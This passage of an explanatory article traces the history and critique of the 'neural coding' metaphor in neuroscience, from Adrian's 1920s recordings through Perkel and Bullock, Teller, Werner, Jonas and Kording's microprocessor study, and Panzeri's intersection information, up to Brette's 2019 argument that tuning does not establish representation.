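# The critique of the neural coding metaphor: correlation, causal role and what brains and networks use

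## What a neural code is and where the term came from (1926–1968)

Neural coding is the part of neuroscience that studies how the activity of nerve cells relates to things outside those cells, such as a light, a sound or the position of a limb. In the narrow sense, a neural code is a correspondence between the two, and neuroscientists say that a neuron "encodes" a stimulus when its activity varies with that stimulus. Many of them also mean that the activity is a message and that the brain reads it. In a 2019 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Romain Brette, a neuroscientist at the Institut de la Vision in Paris, argued that this wider claim does not follow from the narrow one. The journal published the article with twenty-seven commentaries and Brette's reply, *Neural coding* (2019). The vocabulary dates from the 1920s, and some of the scientists who spread it had doubts about it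 early on.

### Spikes, tuning curves and decoding

A neuron's main output is the spike, or action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the cell's fiber (the axon) and alters the activity of other neurons or a muscle at the far end. Spikes in a given fiber have nearly the same size and duration, so differences in the stimulus can show up only in the number and timing of spikes. The firing rate is the number of spikes per unit of time. Researchers can average it over a second or a tenth of a second, or calculate it from the gap between the last two spikes, and these methods can give different results. The measure a researcher treats as the carrier of the code is the coding variable.

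To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter usually varies one property of a stimulus and holds the rest constant. A neuron in the visual cortex, for instance, may fire fast when a bar on a screen is vertical and more slowly as the bar tilts. A plot of the neuron's average response against the tilt is its tuning curve. The mapping from stimulus to activity is the encoding. Decoding goes in the opposite direction, from the activity to an estimate of the stimulus. An experimenter can literally decode, using a formula and a table of earlier trials. Neuroscientists also say that the brain decodes, but it is much less clear what the word means there, since the brain isn't given a table of which stimulus came with which response.

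### Mutual information

Researchers often put a number on the correspondence between stimulus and activity. The usual choice is mutual information, a quantity from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published in 1948. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, builds it up from a single message x with probability p(x). A rare message removes more uncertainty than an expected one, so its information should grow as p(x) shrinks. Two independent messages should together provide the sum of what each provides alone. Their probabilities multiply, however, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. The information in one message is therefore log₂(1/p(x)), measured in bits, and the average over all possible messages is the entropy:

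H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that disappears when one learns the value of a second variable, Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) stands for the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

If two stimuli, leftward and rightward motion, come up equally often, each has probability 1/2 and H(X) is 1 bit. If a neuron always fires 10 spikes for one and 20 for the other, the spike count leaves no uncertainty about the stimulus, and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. If the neuron instead gives the wrong count on one trial in ten, whichever the stimulus, about 0.47 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bit. The mutual information also depends on how often the experimenter presents each stimulus. If nine trials in ten are leftward, the initial uncertainty is only 0.47 bit, and even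 a neuron that makes no errors cannot carry more than that.

For real neurons, researchers usually report bits per second. Rathkopf cites standard estimates from a 1999 review, including 133 bits per second for an auditory neuron in the frog and 294 for a sensory neuron in the cricket. These figures measure how closely spikes track a stimulus, but they do not establish that anything in the animal uses that tracking. On a permissive reading of Shannon, any two neurons whose activity is not statistically independent carry information about each other, which would include a great many pairs in a densely connected brain. Rathkopf rejects this reading as an account of what neuroscientists mean, because covariation is so common that it cannot by itself count as something a neuron is good at.

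### Two neurons and one receiver

Two invented neurons, A and B, illustrate the disputed inference. Both fire 10 spikes for a leftward stimulus and 20 for a rightward one, but only A's axon runs to the circuit that moves the animal. That circuit turns the animal right when it receives more than 15 spikes and left otherwise.

An experimenter who records only from B can set a threshold of 15 spikes and name the stimulus correctly on every trial. B carries 1 bit about the stimulus, as A does, and its activity also predicts without error which way the animal will turn. B could therefore be said to encode the direction of motion, but the animal does not use B to steer, because it turns as before when the experimenter silences B. Silencing A stops spikes from reaching the movement circuit, so the animal turns left whatever it sees. Driving A to 20 spikes during a leftward stimulus makes the animal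 turn right.

In this sense, A has a causal role in the behavior. A variable's causal role is the difference it makes to later activity or behavior when someone changes it and nothing else. A also mediates between stimulus and response, meaning that it lies on the causal path from one to the other. The movement circuit is A's receiver, the part of the system whose activity A's signal changes. B matches the behavior only because the stimulus drives both neurons. Recording more spikes and turns would not distinguish A from B, which requires intervening on the neurons or tracing the wiring.

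Silencing B shows only that this behavior does not depend on it, so B may still have a causal role in another. And because the example is invented, it can prove that inferring use from tuning is invalid, but not how often the inference gives the wrong answer. If most neurons with clean tuning curves resembled A, the inference would usually be right despite being invalid. Experiments are needed to find out how many resemble B.

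The same problem arises in artificial neural networks. These are programs built from layers of simple units, in which each unit computes a number, called its activation, from activations in earlier layers. The activations of one layer define a point in a space with one axis per unit, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of units, such as unit 3 going up while unit 7 goes down by half as much. Researchers look for properties of the input along such directions as well as in single units.

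### Adrian's messages

In the mid-nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz and Emil du Bois-Reymond compared nerves to telegraph wires. Garson (2015), in *The Birth of Information in the Brain*, warns against reading too much into this comparison. Helmholtz may have used it mainly to explain how one kind of electrical impulse can have many effects. The same current can ring a bell or set off a mine, depending on what is at the end of the wire, and in the same way a nerve impulse can produce a movement, a secretion or a sensation of light. Neither man asked how the pattern of impulses in a fiber corresponds to the stimulus.

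On November 3, 1925, Edgar Adrian, a physiologist at Cambridge, and Yngve Zotterman recorded from a sensory nerve in a frog's muscle while they stretched the muscle. They cut away strips of the muscle to reduce the number of active fibers, until the jumbled trace became a regular series of identical waves. This was the first recording from a single sensory neuron. It depended on a three-stage amplifier made of vacuum tubes, which had been mass-produced for military radio during the First World War. Alexander Forbes, a Harvard physiologist who had installed radio equipment on US Navy ships, arranged for Adrian's laboratory to receive its first tubes in 1921.

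In the following years Adrian and several collaborators found the same regularities in one kind of nerve after another. The impulse is all-or-none, so a stronger stimulus does not make it larger. Under a constant stimulus the firing slows down, which is called adaptation. A more intense stimulus makes the neuron fire faster, which neuroscientists later called rate coding. Adrian now regularly described these facts with words such as "message," "signal" and "information," which he had almost never used before 1926 and other physiologists rarely used. Garson noted in an earlier paper that *The Basis of Sensation* (1928) applied "information" to the content of nerve impulses twenty years before Shannon's theory. By 1932 Adrian was calling sensory messages "scarcely more complex than a succession of dots in the Morse Code."

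Garson finds that Adrian thought the function of a sensory neuron was to inform the brain about the environment, which it did by modulating its firing, but did not suppose that anything in the brain corresponds to a reader. For a motor nerve, the receiver is the muscle, and one can check that faster firing makes it contract harder. Adrian's sensory recordings showed that firing follows the stimulus, but an electrode in the frog's nerve could not show what the firing did once it reached the brain.

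### Shannon and Barlow

Shannon's theory gave the word "information" an exact meaning that left out what a message is about. Shannon was studying how to send messages reliably over a noisy channel, and he wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Adrian had wanted to know what a neuron's impulses indicated about the world, but when the neuroscientists Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch applied Shannon's measure to a neuron in 1952, they asked how much information the cell could transmit at most.

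Information theory presupposes that somebody has settled what the signals stand for. McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton (2011), in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, illustrate this with two people on either side of a wall while the neighbors mow their lawns. The pair agree in advance on a codebook in which Beethoven's Fifth means rain tomorrow and a hard rock song means sun. The pieces are so different that the listener will rarely confuse them despite the noise. Because each five minutes of music conveys one of two messages, the pair communicate at 1 bit per five minutes. Without the codebook, the listener would hear the music but not know that it was a forecast. McDonnell and colleagues think information theory is valuable for neuroscience, but they caution that applying its equations to data does not by itself make the results meaningful.

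In *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, Brette treats the missing codebook as decisive. An organism has never agreed on a code with its surroundings, and it has access to only one end of the supposed channel. Brette compares it to someone looking at an old thermometer that has lost its scale. The height of the liquid still carries as much Shannon information about the temperature, but the viewer learns almost nothing from it without other experience to connect it to, such as feeling cold when the liquid is low. The information is there for an observer who sees both the liquid and the true temperature, and in a laboratory that observer is the experimenter. The comparison shows that the bits alone are not enough, though it does not rule out an organism acquiring such a connection, as the viewer of the thermometer can. This bears on later attempts to apply Shannon's scheme to the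 brain, including the one that the psychologist C. R. Gallistel defended against Brette in 2019.

Horace Barlow, a physiologist of vision, applied the communication analogy to the retina, where it fits rather well. The retina has many more light receptors than the optic nerve has fibers, so the eye's output must pass through a bottleneck. In 1961 Barlow proposed the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that early sensory stages transform their signals to reduce redundancy, the part of a signal that could be predicted from the rest. Brette accepts that the optic nerve poses something like a communication problem, since excitation there runs almost entirely in one direction. He also credits Barlow with cautioning, as later users of the idea tended not to, that treating the retina as an encoder leaves out other equally relevant ways of seeing it, for example as part of the animal's reaction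 to particular things that matter to it.

### What Perkel and Bullock required

In January 1968 Barlow was one of 27 scientists who met for three days in Brookline, Massachusetts, to review neural coding. The report on the meeting, Perkel and Bullock's *Neural Coding* (1968), was apparently the first systematic survey of the forms a neural code might take, and an early argument against using the term carelessly. Donald Perkel, of the Rand Corporation, and Theodore Bullock, of the University of California, San Diego, defined neural coding as "the representation and transformation of information in the nervous system" and called the word a metaphor that needed careful qualification. They thought it suited the genetic code, in which one small, fixed set of symbols stands for another. Neurons have no such fixed set, and timing and noise matter a great deal in neural activity. Some participants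 would have preferred "mappings" or "correlates."

Perkel and Bullock required a description of four things for any code:

- the referent, meaning whatever the activity represents
- the transformation, meaning the rule and mechanism that turn the referent into a signal
- the transmission of that signal, including its pathways and timing
- the interpretation, meaning what the target cells do in response

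They avoided the word "decoding" for the last of these because it suggests that the original message is recovered at the far end, which almost never happens in a nervous system. They called a relationship found in recordings only a "candidate code." To establish it as a bona fide code, researchers had to work out its formal properties and demonstrate the circumstances in which the organism uses it. José Segundo, a participant, added that a rigorous demonstration would require recording simultaneously from the neurons that supply the input, those that encode it and those that receive the result. The two authors concluded that probably no proposed code had yet met this standard, usually because evidence about the receiver was missing.

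They used the locust as a cautionary example. Stretch receptors near its wings fire two to four times toward the end of each upstroke when the wings beat slowly, and only once, a little later, when they beat fast. An experimenter recording from one of these fibers can work out the wingbeat's frequency and amplitude and, after some calibration, its phase. Donald Wilson cut the nerve and stimulated the stump electrically. The wings kept beating at the proper frequency as long as the average pulse rate was right, even when the pulses came at random, so the locust apparently did not use the phase information in the fiber.

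This is the two-neuron example in a living animal, except that A and B are two properties of the same fiber. Its firing rate has a causal role in flight, but the fine timing of its spikes has none under the conditions Wilson tested. An experiment that silences the whole fiber can show that the fiber matters to flight, but not which coding variable matters. By contrast, some nerve-muscle junctions in crustaceans are sensitive to the pattern of spikes. They respond many times more strongly to alternating long and short intervals than to even ones at the same average rate, though it remained to be shown that the animals' own nerves normally use such patterns to convey anything.

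Perkel and Bullock still saw a use for decoding. They argued that if the nervous system uses a certain code, an experimenter with the right mathematics can extract at least as much information from the channel as the nervous system can. The best possible decoder, now called an ideal observer, sets a ceiling on performance. If an animal does better than that, it must have other channels or use a different code, so decoding can rule out a candidate code. Barlow suggested a way to support a candidate too. If one code preserves more signal relative to noise than another, it is more likely to be the biological one. It is reasonable to expect evolution to favor such a code, but this is the wrong sort of evidence for whether the code is used, since neurons A and B would score equally.

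Despite their warnings, Perkel and Bullock opened by stating that the nervous system "is a communication machine and deals with information." They doubted that any particular code had been established, but not that there were codes to find. Brette later went further by separating the correspondence, representation and causal influence that the word "code" can imply, and asking for an argument at each step.

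### Did Adrian need the metaphor?

Garson (2019) defends the coding metaphor by pointing to its role in past research. *The origin of the coding metaphor in neuroscience*, a commentary on Brette's article, traces the metaphor largely to Adrian and argues that it drove Adrian's research. The metaphor let Adrian ask how patterns of firing relate to patterns of stimulation, and Garson finds it hard to see how anyone would have asked such questions without it. It also let Adrian ask what a property of nerves is for. For example, adaptation makes sense as economy if a nerve does not need to keep signaling a stimulus that has not changed.

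Brette replied that scientists in other fields routinely study such relations without mentioning codes. Meteorologists, for example, relate atmospheric pressure to rain without thinking that the pressure encodes the rain. Brette agreed that biology needs the concept of purpose, but denied that codes are the only way to think about it. Brette added that the metaphor had misled Adrian because it encouraged the doctrine that firing rate is what matters, whereas later experiments found that the exact timing of spikes matters even in muscle control, the textbook case of a rate code.

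Brette has the stronger argument on whether the metaphor was necessary, since "the firing rate rises with the intensity of the stimulus" states Adrian's finding completely without mentioning a code. The historical claim is harder to settle. Adrian's new vocabulary and the ability to record from a single fiber arrived within about a year of each other, and anyone who could make such recordings would have had reason to vary the stimulus and count the impulses. The charge that the metaphor misled Adrian is weaker than it looks, because speaking of codes does not commit a researcher to the rate doctrine. Researchers who reject that doctrine use the same language. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) presents evidence for fine spike timing across the senses, in vertebrates and invertebrates, and sorts it into types of neural code.

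Garson concluded that the debate should be about whether the metaphor is still useful, not whether it is true. Brette is willing to argue on those terms, and concedes that talk of communication may be useful for sensory receptors, where light has to become an electrical current. Its usefulness is much more doubtful when the supposed message is that the thing in front of the animal is a tree. Brette suggests that "tree" may be a category the mind constructs, in which case the world contained no such message to send.

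## Early doubts about coding claims (1979–2017)

Other scientists had already published most of the objections that Brette brought together in 2019. In 1979 Francis Crick warned of the "overwise neuron," to which researchers attribute more information than its firing can carry. A few years later the vision scientist Davida Teller asked what one must assume before a fact about neurons can explain a fact about seeing.

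### Teller's linking propositions

To get from a physiological fact, such as the firing of a neuron, to a psychological one, such as a person's report of a color, a scientist needs a further statement that mentions both. Teller's *Linking Propositions* (1984) defined a linking proposition as a claim that a particular mapping holds between physiological and perceptual states. Teller observed that vision scientists constantly relied on such claims but seldom discussed them.

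Teller gives an example from color vision. People see reddish yellows and bluish greens, but nobody sees a reddish green. Some cells in the visual pathway fire above their resting rate for light from one part of the spectrum and below it for light from another. A cell cannot do both at once, which seems to explain why red and green exclude each other. But the explanation works only if a person sees red when these cells fire above their resting rate and green when they fire below it. Recordings from the cells cannot establish that, because perception might depend on other cells, further along, that combine the signals differently.

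In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley accepted only one general linking hypothesis as rigorous: if two stimuli cause the sense organs to send identical signals to the brain, the sensations must be identical too. It follows that if two sensations differ, the signals must have differed. But different signals may still produce the same sensation, since the brain may discard the difference at a later stage. Teller therefore stressed that inferring different sensations from different signals needs separate support. A tuning curve shows only that a neuron responds differently to different stimuli, so anyone who uses it to infer what the animal perceives relies on that inference.

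Brindley had dismissed most other linking hypotheses as too loose. Teller preferred to write them down and sort them into families, based on identity, similarity, mutual exclusivity, simplicity and analogy, so that scientists could judge each one. Some of these hypotheses concern the "bridge locus," Teller and Edward Pugh's name for the set of neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of visual perception. In *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, Movshon (2013) writes that testable propositions have the form "people perceive X whenever neurons Y are in states Z," and that neurons Y are hard to find. Anatomists knew of fewer than a third of the possible connections between areas of the visual cortex in 1991 and at least two thirds by 2012, so a signal could reach perception by many routes. The strongest candidate for a bridge locus in the cortex is the middle temporal area (MT),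 which responds to visual motion, but under some conditions people see motion that contradicts what MT's activity predicts.

Movshon concluded that the idea of a bridge locus is too ill-defined to guide research, though not false. That conclusion does not weaken Teller's logical point. If anything, a scientist has more reason to state the linking proposition when there are more routes from a neuron to a percept.

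### Werner's case against the neural code

Gerhard Werner, a neurophysiologist who ended a long career at the University of Texas at Austin, had done research on neural coding himself. In 1965 Werner and Vernon Mountcastle reported that the spike count in fibers from touch receptors was enough to distinguish eight intensities of a stimulus. If the eight are equally likely, that is 3 bits of information, about the limit that psychologists had found for human judgments of this kind. Many researchers looked for codes by such matching, presuming that whichever measure of the spikes agreed best with perception was the code.

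Werner (2011), in *Letting the Brain Speak for Itself*, criticized the whole procedure by which experimenters identify neural codes. The experimenter chooses one scale for the stimulus and another for the response, finds a reliable relation between them, and concludes that the response encodes the stimulus. This does not show that either scale means anything to the animal, whose nervous system has access only to the states of its own neurons. Werner also raised a version of the codebook problem. Shannon's measure requires a list of possible messages, which only the experimenter has.

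Werner traced this view to the cybernetics meetings of the 1940s and 1950s, where mathematicians, engineers and physiologists argued over whether information theory applied to the brain. Heinz von Foerster and Humberto Maturana later developed it into the idea that a stimulus disturbs the nervous system rather than sending it a message, and that the system then reorganizes itself according to its own dynamics. Walter Freeman's recordings from the olfactory bulb of rabbits gave the idea some experimental content. After training, each odor a rabbit had learned to discriminate was accompanied by its own stable spatial pattern of electrical activity. In 1985 Freeman and Christine Skarda granted that describing the bulb as encoding information was seductive, but they considered such phrases "empty rhetoric" in animal physiology because the meaning was in the observer's brain, not the rabbit's.

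Werner's alternative drew on the physics of phase transitions. It treats the brain as a system that keeps itself near a critical point, where a small disturbance can abruptly reorganize it. Werner held that such a system does not process information.

The complaint about the experimenter's scales is sound and doesn't depend on this physics, but it also applies to the alternative. Freeman found the odor patterns as an outside observer, by comparing recordings, so one can ask whether anything in the rabbit responds to them, just as one can with a spike count. The word "disturbance" doesn't remove the question of codes either. In the two-neuron example, neuron A disturbs the movement circuit, and a physiologist still has to find out which property of A's firing disturbs it.

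DeCharms and Zador, in a 2000 review, and György Buzsáki, in a 2010 review, made less radical versions of the point about observers, and Brette credits both.

### Who receives the signal?

Werner wanted to give up Shannon's scheme, in which a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver that decodes it. De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, kept the scheme but complained that neuroscientists apply only half of it. Shannon said little about the receiver because in a telephone system it undoes what the transmitter did. In a brain, nobody knows in advance what the receiver does, or even which part of the brain it is.

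De-Wit and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat, in which a temperature gauge controls the current in a wire that runs to a heater. In the simplest design, the heater is on while current flows. In another, each pulse of current turns the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. In a third, the heater responds only to the precise timing of pulses and ignores a steady current. An engineer who measured the current perfectly but never looked at the heater could not tell these designs apart, and so could not say which property of the current carried the information. Similarly, an encrypted message is noise to anyone without the key. De-Wit and colleagues therefore call something information only if it is a "difference that makes a difference to a receiver."

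They argue that most neuroimaging tacitly treats the experimenter as the receiver of the brain's signals. Researchers show that they can identify a stimulus from a recorded signal, then describe the signal as the brain's representation of the stimulus. That description requires the rest of the cortex to be the receiver.

The standard example is the primary visual cortex (V1), where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells that fire when an edge appears at a particular angle. Saying that such a cell represents an edge assumes that other areas use that one cell's firing. They might instead respond only to a pattern across many cells, or to the timing of the first spikes. Comparing the cell's firing with the animal's behavior helps test this assumption but is not enough, because V1 sends its output mainly to other visual areas such as V2 and MT, and probably not to the motor cortex, which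 controls the animal's response. Researchers also need to show that the firing changes something in V2 or MT.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) widens the gap between what an experimenter can decode and what the brain itself can use. It tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and a typical voxel in V1 contains about 40,000 neurons. Kamitani and Tong found that individual voxels respond slightly more to some orientations than to others, and that a classifier, a program trained to sort patterns into categories, could combine these weak biases to identify the orientation a person was looking at. The classifier draws on voxels from all over V1, but a neuron in V2 receives input from only a small part of V1, so perhaps nothing in V2 can do what the classifier does. A failure to decode also doesn't prove that the information is missing. In one region of the monkey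 brain, Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from fMRI, although single neurons there responded differently to different faces.

Maps in the brain can also mislead researchers. Neighboring points on the retina project to neighboring points in V1, so a researcher can tell where an object is from where the activity is. But a neuron elsewhere in the brain receives only spikes, and it is hard to see how the physical distance between two V1 cells could affect it. De-Wit and colleagues cite DF, a brain-damaged patient whose V1 map is intact but who is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to one another. Her case shows that the map is not sufficient for such judgments, but healthy brains may still use it, because the damage may have destroyed the neurons that normally receive its signals.

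Averaging raises a similar problem in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Researchers average the recordings from many trials to bring out the response to a stimulus, but the participant's brain never has that average, only the activity on each trial. Some peaks in the average may be by-products of combining waves that traveled across the cortex in different directions.

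As a remedy, de-Wit and colleagues propose recording simultaneously from V1 and either V2 or MT, with many electrodes, while an animal performs a visual task. Researchers could then test which aspect of V1's activity, such as the firing rate, the timing or the pattern across cells, best predicts the receiving area's subsequent activity. If timing drove most of the activity in V2, scientists would have to rethink what fMRI can reveal about V1. They cite as a model a study by van Kerkoerle and colleagues, who recorded from V1 and V4, a visual area further along. Signals from V1 to V4 were associated with fast rhythms, and signals from V4 to V1 with slow ones. Stimulating V1 at the fast rhythm increased activity in V4, and stimulating V4 at the slow rhythm increased activity in V1.

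Prediction between areas is still correlation, since V1 activity could predict V2 activity merely because a third area drives both. De-Wit and colleagues, who returned to the argument in a 2019 commentary on Brette, say the aim is to find "what causes what," but the experiment they describe could show this only if it also included stimulation or silencing. Their definition of information is also stricter than mutual information, which requires no effect on a receiver, so it is better understood as a proposal about when neuroscientists should use the word "information."

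### A chip with known workings

Neuroscientists have no known right answer for the brain against which to check their methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the usual methods to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor at every moment. They used three games as "behaviors": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulated chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds without a player.

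For the tuning analysis, they counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, then plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak like the textbook curve of a neuron in visual cortex. Jonas and Kording display five of the tuned transistors, and they know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the game passes through stages that differ both in what is on the screen and in what the processor is doing. The stage of the game would then be a common cause, as the stimulus is for neuron B.

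The lesion analysis disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | about 1,565 |

None of the chip's transistors is specialized for a particular game. They make up general-purpose circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the damaged circuit before its first frame. A neuroscientist who found that damage to one spot abolished one behavior and spared two others might well conclude that the spot was specialized for that behavior. Applied to the chip, that reasoning would wrongly identify 186 specialized transistors, including some for Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game would probably have divided the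 transistors up differently.

The lesion result shows, as Teller, Werner, and de-Wit and colleagues had not, that intervention can correct the error about neuron B and still leave a researcher with a wrong account of what a part does. Disabling a transistor correctly shows that it has a causal role in starting the game, but naming the transistor after the game is a mistake. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition, but behaviors that call on only one operation are very hard to arrange in an animal.

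They also tried Granger causality, a method close to what de-Wit and colleagues had proposed. It tests statistically whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what the second signal's own past allows. They applied it to activity averaged over regions of the chip, and it correctly detected that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the opposite direction, which certainly exists.

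Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the chip differs from a brain in ways that limit the lesson. It is deterministic, it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neurons, and a small team designed it. Losing one transistor often stops the chip from working, whereas most animals can spare a neuron. Pixel brightness is also part of the chip's output, so the tuning curves resemble those of neurons in a movement task more than those of sensory neurons. Jonas and Kording single out five examples and do not report what share of all tuned transistors would mislead, so their study cannot be used to estimate how often tuning misleads in the brain. It does show that the standard methods can produce results that look orderly and publishable but are wrong about function, even with complete data and no noise.

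### Information that reaches the choice

*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) keeps the word "code" but narrows it to those features of neural activity that carry information about the stimulus and whose information the animal uses to choose what to do. Perkel and Bullock had asked for evidence of such use in 1968, and the 2017 paper offered a way to measure it.

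Their measure is called intersection information. The experimenter records a feature of neural activity, such as the spike count, while an animal chooses between two responses, and decodes the stimulus from that feature alone. In its simplest form, intersection information is the probability that the decoded stimulus and the animal's choice are both correct on a single trial. The experimenter compares this with the chance level, which is the product of the two separate probabilities. If the animal uses the feature, it should tend to choose wrongly when the feature is misleading, and the joint probability should exceed the product.

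Suppose an animal sees two stimuli equally often over 100 trials and chooses correctly on 80. The timing of a neuron's spikes identifies the stimulus on 90 trials, but the circuit that makes the choice responds only to the number of spikes. The errors of timing then have nothing to do with the errors of the animal:

| | Choice correct | Choice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Timing indicates the right stimulus | 72 | 18 |
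| Timing indicates the wrong stimulus | 8 | 2 |

Suppose that spike timing identifies the stimulus on 90 of 100 trials and the animal chooses correctly on 80, with both correct on 72. The intersection information of timing is then 0.72, which is the chance level (0.9 × 0.8). Suppose also that the spike count identifies the stimulus on only 80 trials, the same 80 on which the animal chooses correctly. Its intersection information is 0.80, against a chance level of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If the errors fall equally on both stimuli, timing carries about 0.53 bit about the stimulus and the count only about 0.28. A researcher looking for the most informative code would therefore pick timing, even though the animal ignores it.

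Timing even predicts the animal's choice in this example. The two match on 74 trials (both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 2), but only because the stimulus influences both. Researchers therefore usually look for choice information among trials with the same stimulus.

A neural response can carry information about both the stimulus and the animal's choice even when the animal doesn't use the stimulus information to choose. Panzeri and colleagues describe two neurons that both fire their first spike early for a green stimulus and late for a blue one. The sum of the two spike times reveals the color, but only if the time of stimulus onset is known. A circuit that has no access to the onset time can register only which neuron fired first, which is unrelated to the color. If the circuit bases the choice on that order, the pair of spike times carries information about both the stimulus and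 the choice, yet the animal performs at chance. Measuring the two kinds of information separately would not reveal this mismatch, but examining them together on each trial does.

Later researchers have refined the measure. *MINT*, a software toolbox published in 2025, expresses intersection information in bits, as the part of the information in neural activity that concerns both the stimulus and the choice. But according to *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity* (2026), most studies still examine either how neurons encode stimuli or how neural activity predicts behavior, and treat these as separate problems.

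The measure is informative only when there are mistakes. Neurons A and B both indicate the stimulus on every trial and the animal never errs, so intersection information and the chance level are both 1 for each neuron, and comparing them cannot show which neuron the animal uses. If A did make errors and B received a copy of A's signal, errors included, B would score as high as A while contributing nothing to the choice. Panzeri and colleagues therefore treat a high score as a hypothesis that the animal uses the feature. To test it, an experimenter has to set the feature's value directly, so that nothing else in the brain determines it, and see whether the choice follows.

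O'Connor and colleagues (2013) trained mice to locate a pole with their whiskers, and found that both the rate and the timing of spikes in the touch area of the cortex carried information about the pole's location and the mice's choice. They then used optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons fire in response to light, to create the activity without the pole. Spikes at a suitable rate made the mice report a pole that was not there. Tying the spikes to a particular moment in the whisker's movement made no difference, which suggests that the mice did not use the timing even though it carried information.

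Zuo and colleagues (2015) got a different result from rats that told textures apart with their whiskers. Spike timing carried more intersection information than spike count did, and the two together carried more than either alone. When Panzeri and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet tested by intervention whether the rats used timing. Such a test could mislead, because even neighboring neurons in the recordings differed greatly in how their spike timing depended on the texture. A flash of light that made them all fire at once would wipe out those differences, so unchanged choices would not be evidence that the rat ignores timing.

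## Brette's first argument: tuning does not show representation (2018–2019)

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* put out an open call for commentaries on Brette's article, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, while it was still a manuscript. Thompson's *commentary on brette* contains the synopsis of a proposal that the journal declined. The accepted commentaries included *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* by Santoro, Hill and colleagues, which went online on November 28, 2019. In the reply, Brette noted that most commentators agreed that scientists often misuse the coding metaphor, but they disagreed about whether the misuse is built into the metaphor.

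Brette distinguishes three senses of the word "code." Correspondence means that some measure of neural activity varies with a property of the stimulus, so an experimenter who knows the relation can infer one from the other. Representation means that the activity stands for that property to the animal. Causality means that the activity, in the form the experimenter measures, drives what the brain does next. Brette argues that experiments establish correspondence, but scientists draw conclusions from them that depend on representation and causality. In a passage of the manuscript that Thompson quotes, Brette called the coding metaphor "incompatible with the representational requirements of cognition."

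According to Brette, the metaphor begins when a researcher who has measured a tuning curve adds that the brain decodes, reads or interprets the result. That addition needs a linking proposition, in Teller's sense, and Brette's first argument is that correspondence cannot supply it. (The case against the causal sense turns on what a quantity such as a spike count can do, and is a separate argument.)

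### Sensitivity and specificity

Crick's example of an overwise neuron was a cone, a light receptor that the eye uses in daylight. One might say that a cone encodes color because it responds more strongly to some wavelengths than to others, but it also responds more strongly to brighter light. Suppose a cone's response is the light's intensity multiplied by the cone's sensitivity at that wavelength. In the invented numbers below, cone 1's sensitivity is 1.0 at 550 nanometers and 0.5 at 600, and cone 2's is 0.5 at 550 and 0.1 at 600.

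| Light | Cone 1 | Cone 2 | Cone 1 ÷ cone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 nm, intensity 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 550 nm, intensity 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 600 nm, intensity 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 600 nm, intensity 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 |

An experimenter who always used intensity 1 would find that cone 1 distinguishes the two wavelengths perfectly and so provides 1 bit of information about wavelength. If all four lights come up equally often, half the trials produce a response of 1.0, for which either wavelength is equally likely. The mutual information drops to 0.5 bit, although the cone has not changed.

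Cone 1 is sensitive to wavelength because its response changes when the wavelength does. To indicate wavelength, the response would also have to stay the same when other things change. Cone 1's response does not, but the ratio of the two cones' responses does, at least for these four lights. A tuning curve measures only sensitivity, because the experimenter holds everything else constant when measuring it.

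The same is true of the V1 neurons that respond to tilted edges. Their firing depends on the contrast of the edge as well as its angle, and many images without any edge could produce the same number of spikes. Brette therefore argues that "the neuron codes for orientation" means only that its firing rate varies with orientation. Even the neuron's "preferred" orientation depends on the experiment, because it is the orientation of whichever stimulus in the set produces the most spikes, and a different set might give a different answer.

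### Locating a sound

Brette's main example comes from hearing, which he had studied for years. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right. Neurons in the brainstem receive input from both ears, and their firing rates depend on this delay. Each neuron has a best delay, at which it fires most, and a best sound frequency.

Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948 that sound location corresponds to the pattern of activity across neurons tuned to different delays between the ears. Many later researchers took this to mean that the most active neuron indicates the delay. But in small mammals, many neurons have best delays longer than the animal's head can produce. These neurons never reach their peak firing in nature, but their firing changes steeply over the delays that do occur. This suggested slope coding, in which the brain compares the total activity of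 the two hemispheres, regardless of which neurons are active.

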